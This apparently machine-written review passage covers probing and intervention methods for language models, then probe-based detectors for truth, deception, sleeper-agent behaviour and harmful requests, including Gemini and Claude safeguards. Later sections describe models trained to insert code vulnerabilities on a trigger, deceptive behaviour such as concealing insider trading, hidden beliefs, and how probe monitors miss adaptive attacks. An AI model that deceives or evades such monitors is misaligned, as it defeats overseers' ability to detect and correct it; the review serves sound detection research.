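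A probe result and an intervention result can also share an error. If a gender probe gives weight to profession, as in the case that Kumar and colleagues analysed, profession may explain both why the probe scores well and why an edit along its direction changes the output. Suppose this raises the chance of a misleading effect from 0.1 to 0.3. Given an effect, the probability that the model uses gender is then only 0.8/1.1, or 73%. An intervention that does not depend on the probe, such as patching a whole layer between two sentences that differ only in the property, would be more useful as a second piece of evidence.

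### When a patch opens an unused route

Patching a whole layer cannot show which direction within it matters, so researchers also patch single directions. They measure the activation's component along the direction in one run, then set that component to the same value in a second run, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how such a patch can change the output as predicted even though the network does not normally use the direction.

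Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit holds x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes x to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units.

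| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run with x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First run after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced the number the network was using, but h₃ has not changed. The value along the patched direction differs between the two runs only because of h₁, and patching it changes the output only by activating h₂. A probe on h₁ would predict x perfectly even though the network doesn't use h₁, and the patch relies on the same unused information.

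Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with the name that has occurred only once. Researchers had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part.

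The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They ran it once on the hidden units of that MLP and once on the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, and a patch succeeded if it made the model prefer the wrong name. The second column of the table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% would eliminate that preference.

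| What they patched | Preference reduced by | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

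Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of the direction that can influence later layers, whereas most of the effect remained when they did the same in the residual stream. MLP layers leave a lot of room for this kind of error. This one has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so its hidden activations can vary along at least three quarters of their dimensions without affecting later layers.

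In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. When they apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the faithful one, they calculate that removing the disconnected part leaves only 20% of the effect, and the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

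That figure depends on how the researcher scales the remaining vector. The part of the third unit's direction that can affect the output points along (0, 2, 1). If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the patch keeps its whole effect. But the misleading direction also passes the test in this form, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same line. A network with a single output is too simple for the test to distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles.

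The second objection is that the patch in GPT-2 hardly worked. It made the model predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the other measure can be large even when behaviour does not change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the prediction is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that halves the preference is important even if it cannot change the answer alone.

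Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the same task and found nearly the same pattern, with about 70% success in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups agree about where DAS finds a usable direction in GPT-2, and much of their disagreement is over what to call the weak effect in the MLP. A stricter measure of success would have prevented a false conclusion here, but it would not help with a patch that succeeds completely, like the one in the copying network. In that case the researcher needs other evidence, such as the effect of patching the whole component.

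Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on recalling facts in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may simply carry over one answer. Like a probe, a fitted direction needs many training examples and a separate test set.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

DAS looks for straight directions, but a network may not store its variables that way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens without this restriction. They study causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. To change an activation, a researcher transforms it with a reversible mapping, replaces some of the resulting numbers with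 those from another input, and reverses the mapping. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the network's output then matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that each input has its own activation at every layer. For each output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

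The earlier argument about mutual information makes this result less surprising. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently powerful mapping can identify the input and calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires. After the swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the right output. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm, just as an overly powerful probe may itself compute what the network was thought to compute.

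The problem also arises in practice. One experiment used a small network trained to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. Linear mappings fitted the algorithm much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would normally be evidence about where the network computes the comparisons. With non-linear mappings, this difference disappeared. The non-linear mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

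The results were more extreme on the task with two names, which used Pythia language models of four sizes. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but non-linear mappings fitted the same algorithm to randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer mapping fitted the algorithm to this model almost perfectly at every step, including before training, while linear mappings came close to that accuracy only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task.

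Not every fit succeeded. An algorithm that copies one of the vectors before comparing them stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear mapping was too small, because other tests suggested that the network did contain the vector. The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but researchers may not be able to train one.

The problem of how complex a probe should be also arises when researchers intervene on activations. The same controls apply, and at least one earlier study adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. A random network is an especially useful comparison because it cannot have learned the algorithm. The general proof does not apply if the mapping is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes that the network stores the variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since a linear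 mapping may miss a variable and an unrestricted one will find whatever the researcher looks for. The problem is less serious for an edit that only adds a fixed vector, because such an edit can compute very little.

### Benchmarks that score detection and control separately

If accurate probes generally found directions that control a network, more accurate methods would also be better at controlling it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two versions of the language model Gemma 2. Each concept had 144 training texts, and another language model wrote the half that expressed the concept.

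The researchers scored each method twice. The detection score is the AUROC for telling new texts with the concept from texts without it. For the steering score, they added the method's direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each direction, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the result on the other half. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

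| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | – |
| Vector trained only for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods are statistically indistinguishable at detection, but ReFT-r1 steers more than five times as well as the linear probe. A detection score is therefore almost useless for predicting how well a direction will steer. One reason is that the best direction for classifying a feature can differ from the one that changes that feature alone, as it did for number in the earlier example of number and tense.

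A classifier that uses word counts, without the model's activations, scores 0.914, so much of the detection task must be solvable from vocabulary. A probe's score of 0.940 is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed the concept.

The linear probe's poor steering does not show that Gemma does not use these concepts either. The harmonic mean is also low when a direction introduces the concept but spoils the sentence, and the model may use the concept along another direction. Prompting, which does not require finding a direction in the activations, had the best steering score.

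Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a large set of features with only a few active at a time, did badly on both measures. AxBench used automatically written labels to match its concepts to these features, and the paper attributes part of the result to poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead chose and labelled the features with a supervised method, and they report steering close to that of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 on AxBench. The low benchmark score for sparse autoencoders was thus partly due to how the researchers had selected the features.

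Two other benchmarks test interventions. *RAVEL* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity and, separately, whether it leaves the others unchanged. For example, an intervention on the country of Paris should change the model's answer about the country but not about the language. The second score tests for side effects that make edits hard to interpret. *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) has one track for finding the parts of a network that perform a task and another for finding where the network stores a particular variable. On the second track, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. Since DAS trains directly for the effect on the output, this ranking measures how well it finds a successful intervention and does not resolve the problem of unused routes.

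### What it takes to represent a property

Philosophers have asked which of these results would justify saying that a network represents a property. Harding's first two conditions, information and use, correspond roughly to probing and intervention. The third is that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Just as a thermometer can show the wrong temperature, an activation that represents "verb" should be able to do so when the word is a noun.

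This condition matters because an activation that merely correlates with a property cannot misrepresent it. If the network uses the activation as a sign that a word is a verb, then a value that normally marks verbs is an error when it occurs on a noun, and the network should treat that noun as a verb. A good way to test this is to edit the activation so that it is wrong and check whether the output fits the error. Giulianelli and colleagues found less reliable number information before wrong verbs, which may be a case of such an error occurring without editing.

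Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions for the more demanding claim that a model has something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the representation should usually be right about matters on which the model is well informed.
- Coherence: it should respect logical relations, for instance by not treating both a statement and its negation as true.
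- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model's behaviour should depend on it.

A high score on one set of true and false statements is evidence only for the first condition. Researchers can also test coherence and uniformity by checking the probe on negated statements and on subjects that were not in its training data, but they need an intervention to test the last condition. A probe that meets the first three conditions may still track a feature that correlates with truth, such as whether most people would agree with a statement, and the model may or may not use that feature.

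### Matching the method to the claim

Whether a probe is enough depends on what the researcher wants to know, a lesson Ivanova and colleagues drew from neuroscience. They recommend that researchers state their goal explicitly, because a probe that suits one goal may mislead for another, and that they choose the probe's direction and expressivity to suit that goal. Direction is whether the probe predicts the property from the activations or the activations from the property, and expressivity is how complex a relation it can learn. For example, a researcher testing whether an activation reveals a person's gender should use a powerful probe, since any recoverable trace matters. The same probe would be too powerful to support a claim about what the next layer can easily extract.

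Some research goals require interventions. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that experiments on language models could help test theories of how people acquire language, provided that researchers control the models' training data and use causal interventions. Such theories concern the knowledge that produces the behaviour, so finding a syntax tree in the activations with a probe would not be enough to test them.

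Barez and colleagues consider probing appropriate for uses such as establishing that information is present, comparing how strongly different layers encode it, checking for sensitive information, and screening for problems before a closer analysis. They think probing is most productive as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening. They reject using probes alone to claim that a model uses a property, lacks one, or is safe.

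They also consider it inappropriate to use probing results to support causal hypotheses at all. This is too strict if it means that a probe score should not change anyone's opinion. In the invented example, a high score raised the probability that the network uses the property from 50% to 61%, and a low score could lower it substantially. A better rule would be that a probe score cannot settle whether a network uses a property, and that the score's weight as evidence depends on how often it would occur in a network that does not.

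Their practical standards ask researchers to do the following:

1. Report results on control tasks.
2. Use the simplest adequate probe.
3. Test causal relevance with methods such as amnesic probing or patching.
4. Report how scores change across layers as well as the highest score.
5. Distinguish claims about encoding from claims about causes.
6. Repeat the experiment with different random seeds and divisions of the data.

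Only the third standard can show that a network uses the information a probe finds, and it needs its own controls. Barez and colleagues write that if patching a probe's directions shifts the output towards a property, those directions contain information that the model uses. The copying network is a counterexample, because patching a direction that the network did not use changed the output perfectly. Researchers using this standard should therefore compare the patch with a patch of the whole component, test it on inputs that were not used to choose the direction, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.

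## Linear probes as detectors on large language models

Most early probing studies reported a probe's accuracy and did not use its weights. In work on large language models, researchers often treat the weights as a result in themselves, because the weights define a direction they can compare with other directions or monitor while the model runs. "Probe" has therefore come to mean both the direction and a detector that uses it to flag things like false statements or harmful requests. A detector's usefulness depends on how often it errs on new data, not on whether the model uses the information that the detector picks up.

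### Space, time and the linear representation hypothesis

This use of probes relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks represent features linearly, so projecting an activation onto some vector gives a feature's presence or strength (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Most of the earlier evidence concerned features with a few discrete values. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* tested two continuous features, the locations of places and the dates of events.

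They ran names such as "Los Angeles" and "Cleopatra" through Llama 2 models, stored the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict a latitude and longitude or a date. The table gives R² (the share of the variation that a probe explains) on held-out names, for a layer 60% of the way through the largest model.

| Dataset | Names | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
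| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An MLP probe with 256 hidden units did hardly any better than the linear probe, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that space and time are at least linearly decodable. They warn that this does not mean the model uses the directions the linear probe finds.

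A probe can predict latitude from a model's activations even if the model does not represent latitude. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn from its training labels to give the direction for France a weight of 46 and the direction for Kenya a weight of 0, and so place every town near the middle latitude of its country.

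To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place name, they measured error as the share of names whose predicted positions were closer to the place's true location than its own predicted position was, so random predictions score 0.5. On the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out of training. The probe put the left-out countries in roughly the right direction relative to others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, because a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cut across national borders could give the same result. They then looked for individual neurons that respond to space or time and intervened on them, because the probes could not show whether the model uses this information.

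A linear probe can also decode a feature that does not lie along a straight line. If the activations for successive years followed a half-circle, for example, one coordinate would still rise steadily from the first year to the last, so a linear probe could put the years in order. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to look for curves in Llama 2-7b. Its probe learns several smooth functions of the release date, each of which can be predicted by a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.

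### Why a weighted sum can be enough

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* uses the design of transformers to explain why weighted sums work so well on networks full of non-linear steps. Attention multiplies activations by a matrix when it moves information between tokens, and the model's last step multiplies the final activation by another matrix to score every possible next token. Both operations compute weighted sums. Like a linear probe, a step that computes w·h can extract only what lies along w, whatever the context. The paper's main theorem generalises this argument.

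However, the theorem covers only features that a weighted sum can recover, because the paper's definition of a feature that the model communicates requires this. The theorem therefore describes the geometry of these features but does not show that they include the ones researchers care about.

In the paper's experiment, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the usual linear last step. It reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe trained on the same activations got only about 20% of the answers right. In some runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and there the linear probe succeeded. A network with a non-linear last step can therefore store its answer in a form that a linear probe misses. When the last step is linear, as in Alain and Bengio's image networks, a linear probe can read the network's answer at the final layer, but not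 necessarily at earlier ones.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which an activation is just the sum of one vector for each concept it contains:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

This cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, because the sum is the same. Treating "1 in second place" as a separate concept would fix the problem, but language would then need a separate concept for every word in every grammatical role. Zhang and McCoy instead combine a vector f for each item with a vector r for its position:

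h = f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. One can recover the second item by multiplying h by a vector whose dot product is 1 with r_second and 0 with the other position vectors. Each coordinate of the result is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, so a linear probe for "the number in second place" can succeed even though the activation has more structure than a list of concepts.

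Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences. When they replaced the encoder's activation with the fitted version, the decoder still produced the right output 99.97% of the time on average. This result comes closer than a probe score to showing that the network uses the structure, because the decoder had to work from the replacement. For large language models processing simple sentences, the fitted structure explained more than 60% of the variation in the activations. Linear probes calculated from the fitted structure performed about as well as trained probes.

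Some studies examine only the directions that probes learn. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes on OLMo models, one for each moral category, such as care or loyalty, in a psychological theory. The main result is the average cosine similarity between the probes (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles), which was 0.26, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral directions share a common component, but acknowledges that this component may reflect emotional content.

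Checking a probe's direction requires different tests from checking its accuracy. Each of these probes had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions would separate the training data perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 random resamples of the data to see whether its direction stayed the same.

### Detecting true statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to separate true from false statements. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), it was an MLP with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and its input was an activation from one of five layers of OPT-6.7b or Llama 2-7b. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language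 model. The language model only reads statements that the researchers supply, so the classifier detects falsehood rather than lying.

Testing on a new topic rules out some shortcuts but not all. As *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out, Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such classifiers did not generalize to negated statements. They concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. One such feature would be how strongly the words in a statement are associated. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both connect Paris with France, so a classifier relying on that association would label both true.

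A truth probe is also limited by what the model has learned. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 because its public training data let them check which facts the data contained. On questions about those facts, classifiers of Azaria and Mitchell's design scored between 76 and 86 out of 100 across three sizes of the model, and linear probes scored between 71 and 83. On questions about events after the training data ended, the classifiers scored between 28 and 60, and the linear probes between 51 and 64. Ye and colleagues kept only later questions that all the models had answered wrongly every time, which probably exaggerates the drop. But some drop should be expected, because activations cannot reveal whether an event happened if neither the model's training nor the prompt contained information about it.

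### Finding truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may also learn the labellers' mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without true/false labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

1. The researcher turns each yes-no question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
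2. The model processes both texts, and the researcher stores their activations.
3. The researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" texts.
4. A linear probe turns each result into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
5. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

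loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
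| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the loss is the same for a probe that is always right and one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues scored both readings of each probe and reported the better one, so the evaluation needed labels even though training did not. They also describe a way to choose between the readings that, in principle, needs no labels.

The ten test datasets included reviews to classify as positive or negative and factual questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment for any bias towards one answer, and a logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%. CCS did slightly better than the models' answers but missed a good deal of information that a linear probe trained with labels could extract.

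When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations still carried information about the right answers when the model's output was worse. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model.

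Levinstein and Herrmann objected that properties other than truth can also satisfy the loss. For example, a probe that tracked what most people believe could give 1 to one answer and 0 to the other for every question, with a loss of zero. Any assignment of one "true" and one "false" answer to each pair has zero loss if the probe can produce it. One such assignment always picks the "Yes" text, so step 3 is needed to remove this most obvious difference between the two texts. But as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. A low loss therefore shows that the probe has found a consistent way to divide the answers, but the researcher still needs other evidence that it divides them by truth.

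### Detecting deception

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so researchers who train deception probes need examples where they can be fairly confident that the model does. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from the Liars' Bench dataset and counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answers correctly. The labels come from the model's behaviour under different instructions, so they do not depend on a probe.

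Anthropic's 2024 study *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* tested probes on models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code. The probe's direction was the difference between the activations for the two answers to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet it predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers warned that their method of inserting the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect.

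Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, studied more realistic deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, among other data, and tested them on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

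A probe with a similar AUROC can be a much worse detector. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests language models that use tools under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe for falsified reports. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which would raise far too many false alarms in practice. If a few neutral turns score higher than most deceptive ones, AUROC can stay high while the detector misses most cases at a strict threshold.

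The researchers also took activations from a different model than the one whose behaviour they were judging. Gemini had produced the transcripts, and the researchers ran them through GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification that GLM represents when it processes the text. This can help an auditor, but it doesn't measure anything inside Gemini.

Two other 2026 studies tested whether deception probes track what the model itself represents as true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses, which people then reviewed. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Both answers then follow the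 same prompt, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting that the model is playing a role. Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training probes on data in which truth does not correlate with other features such as role-playing.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared detectors on 31 open-weight models that had been prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney could verify the hidden beliefs because they appeared in the trained models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. On prompted lies, every detector worked better on more capable models. On the models with hidden beliefs, the two activation probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities did much worse. A language model that read the written reasoning was still right 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in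 the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Prompted lies are much easier to collect than other kinds, but the results also mean that a detector's success on them is weak evidence that it will work on the others.

### Detecting harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found an even larger drop when they tested probes for harmful requests on new datasets. They trained a classifier on the last activation of each prompt, using one dataset of harmless prompts and one of harmful ones. When the test prompts came from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every model. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4b after training on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval.

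| Test data | Content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | both | 99.6 |
| Dolly | harmless | 84.6 |
| AdvBench | harmful | 34.2 |
| HarmBench | harmful | 29.5 |

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so 29.5% is the share the probe detected. On Gemma-3-27b, a probe trained with a different harmful dataset detected none of them.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammatical form, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The Gemma-3-4b classifier still labelled about three quarters of the harmless versions from AdvBench as harmful. When the researchers rephrased these harmless versions, it correctly labelled 82.7% of them as harmless. The probe had evidently learned much about how its training prompts were phrased. It also relied on individual words,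 since classifiers of this kind raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

A probe can do well on one dataset and badly on another if it relies on phrasing that is common among the harmful prompts in only the first. Suppose 99% of the harmful training prompts and 1% of the harmless ones have a certain phrasing. A probe that detects only this phrasing is 99% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. If only 30% of the harmful prompts in another dataset have that phrasing, the probe detects 30% of them.

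Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases and has no access to the model. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. As with the word counts on AxBench, this makes the probes' scores weak evidence that the probes have found a representation of harm. The comparison covers only the original datasets, so it does not show whether word counts would generalise better or worse than the probes.

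When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts correctly, which was much more reliable than the probes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the probes and not in the models' understanding. This is plausible, but asking the question changes the activations. A model may work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, so a linear probe may not be able to extract the answer from activations recorded without the question.

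### Probes in deployed safeguards

Wang and colleagues trained each classifier on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Developers of deployed systems can use far more varied data, including harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes, so running them takes very little extra computation.

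The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and found that the simplest ones failed on long prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
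| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 |
| Window probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

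The first probe scores each token and averages the scores. If 90 tokens out of 900,000 contain the harmful request, they have one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average, so the probe misses nearly every attack. The second probe keeps a moving average and takes its highest value. It catches the attacks, but a long prompt gives it many chances to score high by accident. It also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

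An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in the average, but in a very long text the many irrelevant tokens can outweigh the few that matter. The window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It did almost as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them, and avoided a 22-fold increase in training cost.

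No classifier was best on every test. The window probe raised false alarms on 6.71% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.09% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it missed 42.46% of the attacks automatically generated to avoid detection, while Flash missed 20.65%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the window probe's error rates on short prompts would mean about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones per million requests, so only about 1.3% of the alarms would be real. A probe is therefore more useful for selecting requests for closer review than for refusing them outright. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result in clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5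 Flash as the second stage, one version had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these comparisons was large. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. Its earlier safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check conversations, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a linear probe as a first check. The probe monitors the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes, and when the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score combines the scores from the probe and the second classifier.

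Linear probes need far less compute than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token in total. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues' training method also addresses a problem specific to monitoring text as it appears. The label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score on that harmless opening. They therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give most weight in the loss to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without penalty.

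| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous system | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of queries, and its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It refused slightly more often than two language models in sequence but used about an eighth as much computation. Its weakness rate is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts, so the small difference from the rate for the two language models could easily be chance.

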